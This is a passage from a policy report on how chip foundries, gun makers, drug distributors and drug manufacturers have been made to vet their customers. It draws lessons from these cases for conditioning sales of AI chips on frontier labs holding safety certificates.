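The November rule took roughly the second course. It formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, but kept the foundry presumption with fewer ways around it. The presumption remains in force but now seems to matter mainly for designers and destinations in the countries where restricted chips need a licence, which since November include Singapore. The government is not publicly known to have punished any foundry for breaking the rule, and Moolenaar had to ask BIS whether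 it had found any chips diverted because a foundry ignored the rule.

The original rule required small designers in allied countries to apply for approval by April 13, 2026, to keep their authorised status. Six days before that deadline, BIS (2026) extended it to December 31. A designer that applies on the last day can stay authorised for 180 more days, until late June 2027. In early December 2026, the easier terms still applied, and the government had yet to vet many of the small designers that use them.

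Taiwan's own export controls matter because most of the chips ship from there. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies need a government permit to export listed technology to them. This gives TSMC a duty under Taiwanese law as well as American law, but the Taiwanese duty also depends on who the buyer is.

### The terms for selling H200s to China

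In January 2026 the US government offered Nvidia and AMD a way to sell some AI chips to China, on conditions that involve closer scrutiny of the buyer's business. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) covers chips with a processing score below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Officials would consider applications for these chips case by case instead of refusing them by default, provided the exporter certified that several conditions were met.

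Some of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter has to show that the sale will not delay any US order or take foundry capacity from chips meant for US users. For any given product, the total computing power it ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. If those customers had received a million H200s, China could get at most 500,000.

Others concern the Chinese buyer. The exporter has to:

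- confirm that no military, intelligence or weapons programme will use the chips;
- describe the building's physical security and how the buyer vets its own customers, so that nobody on a restricted list can rent the chips remotely;
- give BIS a list of planned remote users from China, Russia and six other places;
- verify that a buyer which rents out computing will not transfer the weights, or parameters, of models trained on the chips to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

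The last of these is the closest thing to a safety condition in the current chip rules because it governs what a buyer does with a finished model, though its purpose is still to keep the model from people who should not have it.

The exporter also has to hire an outside laboratory to confirm the chips' performance before each shipment. The laboratory must be American, test in the United States, and have no stake in any party to the sale beyond its fee. It may test a sample instead of every chip, and BIS can disqualify the laboratory at any time.

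In February 2026 Reuters reported that the government was ready to license H200 sales to ByteDance, the Chinese internet company, but that Nvidia had not agreed to the proposed customer-vetting conditions. Nvidia replied that it was an intermediary and could not accept conditions on its customers' behalf. It also argued that impractical terms would drive buyers to foreign chips.

Nvidia's argument about its position has some merit, since only ByteDance can screen the people who log in to ByteDance's computers. But Nvidia would write the contract and could refuse to supply a buyer that rejected the terms. The commercial objection is harder to test. Beijing was discouraging purchases for its own reasons, so the eventual collapse of H200 sales does not show that vetting drove customers away.

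### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

A Chinese company that can rent chips in Malaysia does not need to import them, and the November 2026 rule extends vetting to such arrangements. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any data centre that it knows will provide significant computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres must all investigate whether such companies directly or indirectly own or control their customers. The agency's own press release (BIS 2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

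"Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. That is very little computing power by frontier standards, since 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations at the speeds assumed earlier for the sample clause. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an owner cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings.

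The duty also continues after the sale. If a data centre later takes on a large Chinese customer, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Centres that already served such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of past arrangements contestable, so companies may well challenge them before the comment period ends on January 19.

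One exception lets Chinese companies keep renting chips for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos to show people, because BIS thinks these pose less of a threat. To use the exception, a data centre has to know roughly what its customer is running. Governments are therefore already willing to make suppliers ask what customers are using the chips for, as well as who they are.

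The rule also requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American lab could build a data centre in Malaysia under that exemption without anyone asking about its safety practices.

### What a safety version would need

These rules are good evidence that a state can make chip suppliers vet their customers. Foundries apparently kept following the 2025 rule even when its legal basis was in doubt, and TSMC gave up business because of its own checks and the government's. The evidence that vetting stops determined smugglers is weaker, because an outside company found the Huawei dies and successful smuggling goes undetected.

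None of the rules depends on whether a lab is careful. Alphabet and Meta, which both train large models, have been approved designers from the start because officials trust them not to divert chips to China. A regulator could use much of the same system for safety but would have to change what companies check.

| Part of the system | Export rules now | A safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs vetting | Chip designers, certain foreign buyers, data centres with Chinese customers | Any lab planning a training run above a set size, including American ones |
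| What blocks a sale | Country, ownership, military links, no proof that a chip is harmless | No valid certificate of the lab's safety practices |
| Who provides the evidence | Designers, packaging companies, chip-testing laboratories | Independent evaluators with access to the lab's models |
| What happens after the sale | Quarterly reports, a new licence if the customers change | Renewal after each large training run, reports of serious incidents |

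The presumption is the most useful part to copy. TSMC holds the Singapore designer's order until someone produces the right evidence, and it does not have to prove that the designer is dishonest. Under a similar rule for AI labs, a cloud provider ordering 50,000 chips for a lab would give Nvidia the lab's certificate number. Nvidia would look it up on a government list and hold the chips if the certificate had expired.

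The independence terms for chip-testing laboratories could apply to AI evaluators with few changes, but the tests themselves would be harder to adapt. A chip laboratory compares a handful of measurements with published limits, while there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe enough to use. The regulator would have to write that standard, keep it current and hear appeals from AI labs that failed it. It would also need a new law for sales within the United States.

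A law that made suppliers enforce AI safety conditions would also have to decide how far they are liable for mistakes. A supplier that can be fined even when a customer has lied to it will tend to refuse any customer it has doubts about. TSMC's pause in November reportedly held up shipments to Chinese designers while they proved that their chips were allowed, and many of those chips were for phones and cars. Under a safety rule, a new lab with an unfamiliar evaluator might face the same kind of delay. The law could prevent much of this by protecting suppliers that checked a valid certificate in good faith, and fining only suppliers that shipped without one and evaluators that signed a false one.

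## Gun makers and the dealers they supply

US law requires foundries to vet their customers. It requires much less of American gun makers, which may sell to any licensed dealer, so their record is a fair test of whether an upstream seller will police its buyers voluntarily. Few gun makers have tried, and after Smith & Wesson promised to police its dealers in 2000, its sales fell by about half.

### How a gun gets from the factory to a crime

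A gun maker usually sells to distributors, which sell to shops, which sell to the public. All three businesses need a federal licence, but only the shop meets the buyer and runs the background check. Someone who would fail the check can send a friend with a clean record to buy the gun. This is called a straw purchase and is illegal.

When police recover a gun, they can ask the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to trace it. ATF starts with the maker's records and follows the serial number through the distributor and the shop to the first buyer. If less than a year has passed since the sale, investigators suspect a straw purchase.

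In 1998 data, ATF found that 1.2% of dealers had sold more than 57% of traced crime guns. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* (Laqueur, McCort and colleagues, 2023) points out that this statistic ignores how many guns each dealer sells, though on that figure a maker could deal with most of the problem by dropping those few dealers. If one dealer sells 5,000 guns a year and 50 are traced, while another sells 200 and 10 are traced, the first has five times as many traces, but a gun sold by the second is five times as likely to be traced.

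Laqueur and colleagues studied more than 380,000 guns that California police recovered from 2010 to 2021, matching them to sales records where they could. One-tenth of dealers had sold 95% of the crime guns, but after adjusting for sales volume, about 12.5% of dealers accounted for close to 25%. A maker that stopped supplying those dealers would address perhaps a quarter of the problem, and less if the dealers' customers bought elsewhere.

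Traces are also incomplete, because police do not trace every gun and home-made "ghost guns", roughly a fifth of the guns recovered in California in 2021, have no record of a retail sale. *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery*, which covers California sales from 1996 to 2021, nevertheless found that guns were more likely to end up in crime if a larger share of the dealer's sales the year before had done so. A maker could use a dealer's history to help identify the riskiest dealers it supplies.

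### What Smith & Wesson promised

By early 2000, cities and counties had filed 29 lawsuits against the gun industry. Smith & Wesson was then the largest American handgun maker and was owned by the British company Tomkins. On March 17, it signed an agreement with the Treasury, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and several states and cities. The governments agreed to drop their suits against it and not to file similar ones.

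Some terms concerned the guns themselves, such as built-in locks and a hidden second serial number. The more unusual terms concerned dealers. Smith & Wesson would supply only distributors and dealers that signed a code of conduct, which HUD's *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury* summarises. Among other things, a dealer had to:

- wait for a completed background check, however long it took;
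- hand over only one handgun on the day of a multiple purchase, and the rest after 14 days;
- sell only to people who had passed a safety course or exam;
- train and test all employees on how to spot straw purchasers;
- carry at least $1 million of liability insurance for each incident;
- report ATF's trace requests to the manufacturer.

The full text (Treasury and HUD, 2000) also sets out how to cut off a dealer. If Smith & Wesson learned of a breach from a credible source, it had to stop sales at once or write to the dealer within seven business days. The dealer then had 15 days to respond. If the company found a breach, it would send no more guns until the dealer complied. If the company failed to act, an oversight commission could order a cut-off. The makers chose only one of its five members.

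A dealer could also lose its supply if a disproportionate number of its guns turned up in crimes within three years of sale, even if nobody had shown that it broke a rule. This clause would take effect only after the commission had worked out a formula for "disproportionate". The agreement thus had all four parts of a workable condition, but the parties had postponed the hardest part, setting the standard, for its most ambitious clause.

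### The boycott and the sale of the company

The National Rifle Association called the agreement "an act of craven self-interest" (NRA, 2000), and some gun owners vowed to boycott the company. Dealers objected that the text seemed to govern everything in their shops, including other makers' guns and any magazine holding more than ten rounds.

In April Smith & Wesson, which was facing a boycott over the settlement, published a clarification saying that the terms applied only to its own products and mostly described what it already did. This did not win over its critics, and it annoyed gun-control advocates. One such group, the Violence Policy Center, called the settlement a sham in *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000).

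Governments tried to make up for the lost business. HUD and the mayors of Atlanta, Detroit and Miami said they would favour Smith & Wesson when buying police guns, and the Clinton administration announced that 28 cities and counties would give preference to makers of "safer" guns that endorsed a code of conduct, according to the trade journalist Robert Hausman. Other makers still did not join the agreement. Beretta explained its refusal in the NRA's *Beretta Statement On The S&W Agreement* (2000).

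A Smith & Wesson spokesman later said that sales had fallen by roughly half, according to Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet* (2001). The company laid off about 125 workers in October 2000, and Sturm, Ruger overtook it as the largest handgun maker. Handgun sales were also falling across the country, so the boycott was not the only cause. ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* quotes the owner of a big Georgia gun shop whose sales had dropped by about 20% in a year. Even if the whole market had shrunk that much, Smith & Wesson's sales would have been 37.5% lower than if they had followed it.

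In May 2001 Tomkins sold Smith & Wesson to Saf-T-Hammer, which specialised in gun safety devices, for $15 million in cash. Tomkins had paid $112 million for the company in 1987, but the difference between the two prices exaggerates its loss, since Smith & Wesson also owed Tomkins $30 million on a note, according to Bangor Daily News' *Smith & Wesson sold to Arizona firm*.

The agreement fell out of use without formally ending. While the dealer code was still a draft, Hausman reported that Smith & Wesson had renewed its distributors' contracts on the terms that applied before the agreement. The company's new owner told the Associated Press that it needed to meet with the lawyers from both sides. By then George W. Bush had replaced Clinton, and his administration did not enforce the agreement. Smith & Wesson did later fit internal locks to its revolvers, which it could do without anyone else's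 cooperation.

### What happened when someone policed the dealers

Smith & Wesson's code was never properly tested, so the best evidence on whether such rules work comes from places where newspapers, police or courts put pressure on dealers. Daniel Webster, a public-health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, has studied several of these cases. His team typically counts the guns that police recover within a year of retail sale, before and after a change, and checks whether the count also changed for other dealers or in other cities.

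One Milwaukee shop sold more than half of the crime guns that police in the city recovered soon after sale. In May 1999 the press reported that the shop led the country in crime gun traces, and within days it stopped selling the cheap handguns that criminals favoured. *Expert Report* (Webster, 2025) found that the number of its guns that police recovered within a year from someone other than the buyer then fell by 66%. Even for the types of gun it still sold, the number fell by 48%, which suggests that its staff had also become more careful. The flow of new guns to criminals across the city fell by 44%, so buyers did not all go to another shop.

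The improvement did not last. In 2003 Congress restricted what ATF could publish about traces, and Webster reports that the shop's count then rose by 203%. In 2011 ATF revoked the licence of the shop, by then called Badger Guns, but the business kept applying for new licences under other names, according to The Trace (2015).

*Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers on the supply* (Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues, 2006) examined three cities that had run undercover stings and sued the dealers they caught. In Chicago, the flow of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by 46%, with a margin of error from 31% to 59%. In Detroit it fell gradually, and in Gary, Indiana, it did not change significantly.

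New York City targeted dealers in other states whose guns kept reaching its streets. Its investigators staged obvious straw purchases, and 24 dealers that made the sales settled with the city, agreeing to follow a set of sales practices and accept a court-appointed monitor. Webster obtained sales records from ten of them. The probability that New York police would later recover a gun these dealers sold fell by 82%.

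The effects are large, but they come from a few places that were not chosen at random. Cities crack down on dealers with unusually bad numbers, which tend to improve somewhat on their own. The ten New York dealers with usable records may not resemble the other 14. All the studies measure recovered guns, not shootings. Webster wrote his 2025 summary as a paid expert for Philadelphia, which was suing two gun businesses. Even so, the Chicago result and the rise and fall in Milwaukee are hard to explain unless a seller's practices matter a good deal.

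The studies provide much less evidence about makers. A maker could in principle demand the same practices from dealers that New York's monitor did, but no maker did so in these cases.

### The shield law and Mexico's lawsuit

Lawsuits were the main pressure on gun makers to act, and had begun to have some effect. In 2004 the maker of the rifle that the Washington snipers used agreed, in a settlement with victims' families, to inform its dealers about safer sales practices. A year later Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun companies over crimes that others commit with their products. The act gave makers that had refused to sign anything in 2000 broader protection than Smith & Wesson had negotiated, without their making any concessions.

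The act's most important exception here allows a suit if a company caused the harm by knowingly breaking a law on the sale or marketing of guns. Mexico tried to use this exception against seven American makers, arguing that they had aided and abetted dealers who sold guns to traffickers. It complained, among other things, that the makers kept supplying dealers they knew to be corrupt and did not impose controls on them.

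In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit. Aiding and abetting requires "culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and a merchant is not an accomplice merely for knowing that some customers will misuse its goods (Weil, *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable*, 2025). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer does not share the guilt of every independent shop that it "fails to make follow the law" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). She also stressed that the makers sold to independent distributors, not directly to dealers.

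Nvidia could make the same argument about the server makers and cloud providers between it and a lab. But the shield law does not cover chips, and the ruling is about aiding and abetting, so it would not decide an ordinary negligence claim. Liability is still a weak incentive for chipmakers, for other reasons.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued that Mexico was blaming the gun industry for practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit", according to Howe's *Justices reject Mexico's suit*. That objection applies with more force to AI, because a lab that skips a safety test may be breaking no law, whereas a dealer who knowingly makes a straw sale is committing a crime.

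### State laws that require "reasonable controls"

Some states have since enacted the missing prohibition. A 2021 New York law requires gun companies to use reasonable controls and procedures to prevent their products from being unlawfully sold, possessed or used in the state. Because the law governs the sale and marketing of guns, a knowing violation can fall under the exception in the federal liability shield. The industry's trade association challenged the law, and a federal appeals court upheld it in July 2025, according to Best Lawyers. The gun-control group Giffords counts ten states with laws requiring responsible business practices.

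The city of Rochester is suing the gun makers Smith & Wesson, Glock, Ruger and Taurus. Its *Rochester First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the four companies together account for over 40% of the identified crime guns recovered in the city in recent years, and that they could save lives by controlling distribution. No court has tested these claims yet, and the companies' share must partly reflect how many guns they sell. However, Kravitz cites a 2003 decision in which a federal judge found that makers and distributors could use traces and other information to substantially reduce the number of guns leaking into the illegal market. The plaintiff, the civil-rights group NAACP, lost on other grounds.

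Laws of this kind give makers less reason to stay ignorant about their dealers, because failing to look can itself be the violation. But "reasonable" is vague, so makers may learn what it means only after somebody sues them. A similar law for chips would push Nvidia to require whatever outside audit existed, because doing so would be good evidence that its controls were reasonable.

### A few labs instead of thousands of shops

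Frontier labs are easier for a chipmaker to keep track of than gun shops are for a gun maker. The United States has thousands of gun shops but only a handful of frontier labs, so Nvidia doesn't need trace statistics to identify the labs and could look at each one separately. A lab also can't close and reopen under a new name over a weekend, as a small shop more or less can.

Gun makers have better evidence than chip suppliers do. A dealer can have hundreds of traces, enough to compare it with other dealers, while serious AI incidents are too rare for that. The lesson about sales volume still applies, because the lab that runs the most AI agents will probably have the most incidents. A supplier that only counted incidents might punish the biggest lab and overlook the most careless one.

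The boycott of Smith & Wesson should worry a chip supplier most. Gun buyers who disliked the company's agreement could buy a Ruger instead, often in the same shop, whereas a lab that dislikes Nvidia's terms may wait a year for enough replacement chips, at least while the shortage lasts. But many of the people who deserted Smith & Wesson were ordinary gun owners with little to fear from stricter checks on dealers. They objected to the principle or feared further restrictions. A bank or a foreign government might likewise take a condition aimed at frontier labs as a sign that Nvidia could one day restrict other customers too, and move some orders to AMD or Google. A few customers provide so much of Nvidia's revenue that they could put pressure on it without a group like the NRA to organise them.

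Smith & Wesson's agreement gave it little protection if it acted alone, because it stayed bound by its promises even if no other maker signed. It also had to match any stricter terms adopted by makers that, together with Smith & Wesson, accounted for at least half of US handgun sales. A chip supplier could instead announce that its condition will start only once suppliers of, say, 80% of AI chips have adopted the same one. That would limit its losses, but competition authorities might read the announcement as an invitation to collude. A government could set the same threshold by rule without that risk.

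## Drug makers and distributors as monitors of their customers

American drug companies refuse customers far more often than gun makers do. The law requires distributors of opioid painkillers to stop suspicious orders from pharmacies. Several manufacturers have kept their drugs out of executions, although no American law required them to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the makers of some dangerous drugs to supply only doctors and pharmacies that follow a safety procedure.

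### How opioid distributors watch orders

Opioids such as oxycodone and hydrocodone relieve severe pain, but they are addictive and can kill. Makers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A distributor must have a system to identify suspicious orders, including those of unusual size, frequency or pattern, and must report them to the DEA. It can then refuse to ship the order, or investigate and ship only if it finds that the drugs are unlikely to reach the illegal market.

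Masters Pharmaceutical, a mid-sized distributor, built such a system after paying the DEA $500,000 in 2009 to settle an earlier case. *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Pillard, 2017) describes how it worked. For each drug, the software set a pharmacy's limit at its highest monthly total from the previous six months. It held any order that pushed the pharmacy's total for a 30-day period over that limit, as well as orders that came too often or at odd times. Staff then had to call the pharmacy, check its explanation independently, and compare the order with a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed the month before.

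The three largest distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), set looser limits. AmerisourceBergen set a pharmacy's limit at three times its average orders over four months, while Cardinal used four times the average for pharmacies of similar size, according to Keenan (2025), in *Cabell County Commission v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*.

Suppose a pharmacy orders between 8,000 and 10,000 pills a month, with an average of 9,000. Masters' software would hold any order that took the monthly total past 10,000. AmerisourceBergen's formula would let the pharmacy order up to 27,000. If it ordered almost that much for four months and the company then recalculated, the new limit would be about 81,000. A limit based on a buyer's own history can catch a sudden jump, but it adjusts to steady growth and misses a buyer that has ordered too much from the start.

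### Why the monitoring failed

Over ten years, distributors shipped 20.8 million opioid pills to pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, a town of about 3,000 people, or nearly 700 pills a year for each resident. One pharmacy in Kermit, population 406, received almost nine million in two years. These figures come from the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), which also found that the three big distributors sent the state more than 900 million doses of hydrocodone and oxycodone between 2005 and 2016. Pharmacies also serve people from outside their towns, but hardly enough to explain these shipments.

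The distributors had large compliance teams, and the DEA had not objected to the design of their systems. But the distributors earned money only on the pills they shipped, and they controlled the limits on each pharmacy's orders. When a pharmacy came close to its limit, they often raised it. An AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies that they were nearing their limits so that the pharmacies could ask for an increase and avoid "a bunch of orders" going to the DEA. Between 2007 and 2011, the company logged 775 orders above the limit from one pharmacy in Cabell County, West Virginia, and reported 16 of them as suspicious.

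Masters' staff got around their own software in a similar way. They deleted held orders, or reduced them until they looked normal, and then shipped them without telling the DEA. One pharmacy said it placed large oxycodone orders because it served two small nursing homes, and nobody at Masters recorded the homes' names. Employees sometimes noted that they were filling an order "with reservation".

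A distributor that dropped a pharmacy could lose the business to a competitor. The House committee found that other distributors had stepped in to supply suspect pharmacies, either because they investigated less thoroughly or because they ignored what they found. The DEA collects data on opioid sales from all distributors, so it could have seen totals that no single company could, but the committee concluded that it had not used the data effectively.

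The distributors argue that they filled orders from licensed pharmacies, which were filling doctors' prescriptions. A trial judge accepted this defence in 2022, in a suit by Cabell County and the city of Huntington against the three biggest distributors. Good-faith prescribing was a major cause of the flood of pills. But the top 1% of prescribers in the county accounted for over 40% of the doses in a given year, and the distributors had access to data that would have identified these prescribers. In October 2025 an appeals court threw out the judgment, partly because the judge had misread the distributors' legal duties, and sent the case back.

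### Masters, Mallinckrodt and the customer's customer

The DEA revoked Masters' registration in 2015, which barred it from selling controlled drugs. Masters argued that an order became suspicious only after its staff had investigated and found it to be so. The appeals court rejected this in 2017, ruling that an order held by the software was suspicious, and had to be reported, unless someone dispelled the suspicion. The ruling places the burden of proof where the foundry rule does, since the goods wait until someone produces the right evidence. It also prevents a company from avoiding its duty to report by leaving its inquiries unfinished.

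Mallinckrodt's case reached one step further up the supply chain, to a manufacturer. Mallinckrodt made generic oxycodone and sold it to distributors, but it had a good idea which pharmacies bought the pills because it held resale data for its own commercial reasons. Drug makers give certain pharmacies and clinics a discount through a "chargeback." The distributor sells at the lower price, then claims the difference from the maker and reports who bought the drugs.

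In July 2017, Mallinckrodt paid $35 million to settle allegations that it had failed to report suspicious orders, and agreed to search data on its distributors' sales for suspicious transactions. The government wanted makers to go beyond "know your customer" to "know your customer's customer" (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of New York, *Mallinckrodt agrees to pay record $35 million settlement for failure to report*). Ropes & Gray (2017), the law firm that negotiated the settlement, objected that this duty had "uncertain regulatory support". The objection has some force, because a settlement binds only the company that signs it and no court had tested the government's theory.

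The principle is still useful for chips. It requires a supplier to use its existing sales information for safety as well, without gathering new information about distant buyers. Nvidia already keeps records to estimate its indirect customers' spending, and a regulator could ask it to search those records for a lab that had failed an audit.

### The shared clearing house

Thousands of lawsuits by states, counties and cities led to national settlements. McKesson, Cardinal and AmerisourceBergen agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Opioid Litigation* (2025). Janssen, a manufacturer, agreed to pay up to $5 billion, and the pharmacy chains Walgreens and CVS nearly $5 billion each.

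The distributors also accepted ten years of rules on how they monitor pharmacies. *Injunctive Relief* (2022), the part of the settlement that contains these rules, answers the earlier failures almost one by one:

- Sales staff may not set or change a pharmacy's limit, and they cannot lose pay because the company drops a customer over suspected diversion.
- The distributor may not tell a pharmacy what its limit is, warn it that it is getting close, or suggest that it ask for a higher one.
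- The distributor must block any order that exceeds the limit and report it to the states that want such reports.
- It must tell the states within five business days when it drops or rejects a pharmacy over diversion concerns.

The most original part is a data clearing house, which the distributors pay for and an outside contractor runs. The states and the distributors each choose half of the panel that oversees it. It collects every sale the three companies make to pharmacies, and aims to add data from other distributors and from the pharmacies themselves. A pharmacy that buys a modest amount from each of three distributors would look ordinary to each of them, but the clearing house could add up its purchases. Each distributor sees the combined figures, with commercially sensitive details hidden. In a later phase, the clearing house could set the limits and tell distributors which shipments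 to hold, though each distributor may opt out of this.

A similar body could help detect when a lab splits a large training run between two cloud providers. If providers reported each customer's computing use to an independent contractor, the contractor could add the two halves together without showing either provider the other's business.

### Did monitoring improve?

Pressure changed what distributors reported. McKesson sent the DEA almost no suspicious orders in 2008 and 2009, then more after the agency reprimanded it, and by 2013 it was raising fewer customers' order limits. It is much less clear whether this reduced addiction or deaths. Deaths involving opioids rose by 67% between 2017 and 2023, well after the big distributors had tightened their checks, because heroin and then illegally made fentanyl had replaced prescription pills as the main causes of death. Distributors don't sell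 those drugs, so stricter monitoring could not stop users from turning to them.

The new limits also hurt legitimate patients. NCJA's *Patients find it hard to get drugs under opioid settlement* reports that pharmacists could previously explain a surge in demand and still get the drugs. Under the settlement, supplies stopped without notice once a pharmacy reached a limit that nobody was allowed to reveal. Ilisa Bernstein of the American Pharmacists Association said this had caused "havoc" for some pharmacies. The limits reportedly made some pharmacies hesitant to order even buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction.

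Keeping order limits secret makes sense when the aim is to catch a dishonest pharmacy, which could otherwise keep its orders just below the limit. But a buyer can't meet a standard it doesn't know, so secrecy is less useful for getting honest buyers to behave more safely. Since that is the main aim of a safety condition for AI labs, its standard should be public, even if inspectors keep the timing of their checks secret.

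### Lundbeck, Pfizer and lethal injection

Most American executions use drugs that hospitals also need. For decades, many states began lethal injections with the anaesthetic sodium thiopental. Hospira, its only American maker, had planned to produce it in Italy but stopped making it in January 2011, after Italy demanded assurances that none would reach prisons. States switched to pentobarbital, a sedative that doctors use for severe seizures. The licensed injectable version, Nembutal, came from the Danish company Lundbeck.

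Lundbeck opposed the use of its drug Nembutal in executions, but it had never sold directly to prisons. It considered withdrawing the drug but decided that patients needed it. In July 2011 it stopped supplying Nembutal through ordinary wholesalers and switched to a single specialty distributor. It reviewed each order and rejected those from prisons in states that carried out lethal injections. Buyers had to sign a form stating that the drug was for their own use and promising not to make it available for executions or resell it without written permission. When Lundbeck sold Nembutal to the American company Akorn that December, Akorn agreed to keep the restrictions.

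Pfizer, which had bought Hospira in 2015, adopted a broader version in May 2016. It covered seven drugs, including the sedative midazolam, the paralysing agent vecuronium and potassium chloride, which stops the heart. Pfizer limited sales to chosen wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers, on condition that they did not resell the drugs to prisons for lethal injections. Government buyers had to certify that they would use the drugs only for patient care. More than 20 American and European companies already had restrictions of some kind, so Pfizer's decision closed the last open-market source of approved drugs for use in executions.

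These terms closely resemble a safety condition set by a supplier. The drugs have many good uses, the maker objects to one of them, and the promise has to pass through an intermediary. The makers also risked very little money, since prisons buy tiny quantities.

### How the states got around the makers

The contracts failed when a buyer concealed its purpose. In 2017 McKesson sued Arkansas, saying the state's prison department had ordered vecuronium through an account that implied medical use. McKesson had asked for the drug back and refunded the price, but Arkansas kept the drug. A judge blocked its use, the state's supreme court lifted the order, and Arkansas executed four men in eight days. Alvogen, a drug maker, had more success in Nevada in 2018. The state had bought Alvogen's midazolam through Cardinal Health, and a judge stopped an execution on the day it was due.

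Most states found other routes:

- **Other suppliers.** Texas, Missouri and Georgia bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and had no contract with Lundbeck or Akorn. In 2013 a Texas pharmacy asked for its pentobarbital back when its name became public, and the state refused.
- **Secrecy.** Many states then made the identity of their suppliers confidential. South Carolina passed such a law in 2023, obtained pentobarbital within months, and in September 2024 carried out its first execution in 13 years.
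- **Other drugs.** Florida, Ohio, Oklahoma and others tried midazolam, and several of the resulting executions went badly. Joseph Wood took nearly two hours to die in Arizona in 2014. Florida later switched to the anaesthetic etomidate.
- **Other methods.** Alabama carried out the first execution by nitrogen gas in January 2024. South Carolina shot three prisoners in 2025.

The substitutes could be expensive. Indiana paid $900,000 for pentobarbital before resuming executions in December 2024.

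The United States executed 46 people in 2010, 20 in 2016, 11 in 2021 and 47 in 2025, the most since 2009. Florida carried out 19 of the 2025 executions, and 39 of the 47 were by lethal injection. The drug makers' restrictions probably explain part of the fall after 2010, especially in states that said they could not find drugs. But executions had already halved between 1999 and 2010, and the pandemic held down the 2021 figure. The later rise shows that a determined government can replace a supplier's product in about a decade.

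Ohio is an exception, having executed nobody since July 2018. Governor Mike DeWine said he feared that if the state used a company's drugs in executions, drug companies might stop selling it the medicines that its other programmes needed. The threat of losing a whole range of products was apparently more effective than restrictions on the execution drugs alone. A chip supplier could use similar leverage, since a lab that buys its AI chips elsewhere may still need the supplier's networking equipment, but competition authorities take an interest in that kind of pressure on customers.

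### Thalidomide's safety programme

Around 1960, thalidomide, then a sedative sold in many countries, damaged more than 10,000 babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. The FDA had kept it off the American market. In 1998 the agency approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that its maker, Celgene, control every step from the factory to the patient. Thalidomide later became an important treatment for a blood cancer, multiple myeloma. For a woman who could become pregnant, the procedure is roughly this:

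1. The doctor registers with the programme, explains the risks and enrols the patient, who signs an agreement.
2. The patient uses reliable contraception and has two negative pregnancy tests, the second within 24 hours before the first prescription. She goes on having tests throughout treatment.
3. The doctor and patient answer a short survey, and the doctor gets an authorisation number for the prescription.
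4. A certified pharmacy checks the number with the programme and receives a confirmation before it dispenses the drug.
5. The pharmacy supplies at most 28 days' worth, with no automatic refills, so the checks start again the next month.

Celgene shipped only to certified pharmacies and could cut off any that skipped the required steps. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA general power to require such programmes, called risk evaluation and mitigation strategies (REMS). Some require only information for doctors, while the strictest limit distribution.

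The results for thalidomide are good. More than 100,000 patients registered in the early years, and reviewers found only a handful of pregnancies among them. The number was low partly because many patients were men or older women. Brazil, where leprosy patients received thalidomide under looser controls, still had new cases of birth defects in the 2000s.

The same approach worked less well for isotretinoin, an acne drug that also causes birth defects and has far more young women among its users. A stricter programme called iPLEDGE began in 2006. Researchers at the health-care group Kaiser Permanente found that the rate of pregnancies during treatment fell only from about 3.1 to 2.7 per 1,000 courses, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients can still become pregnant between the monthly tests. The programme also relies on a single system, so one fault can disrupt treatment for all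 patients. When iPLEDGE moved to a new website in December 2021, doctors, pharmacists and patients could not log in, and many patients missed their treatment.

### Safety as a reason to refuse a rival

A company that wants to sell a generic drug first has to show that it works the same way in the body as the original. It needs samples of the original for the comparison, typically 1,500 to 5,000 pills or other units. It can usually buy these from a wholesaler, but when distribution is restricted, only the brand-name maker can supply them.

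Some makers refused to sell samples to generic drug companies. One such company, Mylan, tried for years to buy samples of thalidomide and a related cancer drug, Revlimid, from Celgene. Revlimid brought in $9.7 billion in 2018. Celgene said it was protecting patients. The FDA could review a generic company's safety precautions and tell the maker that a sale would not break the rules, but it could not force the maker to sell. Mylan sued in 2014, and Celgene settled five years later. Celgene had also patented parts of its safety system, so a rival that copied the precautions might infringe the patents. The patent office later held those claims invalid.

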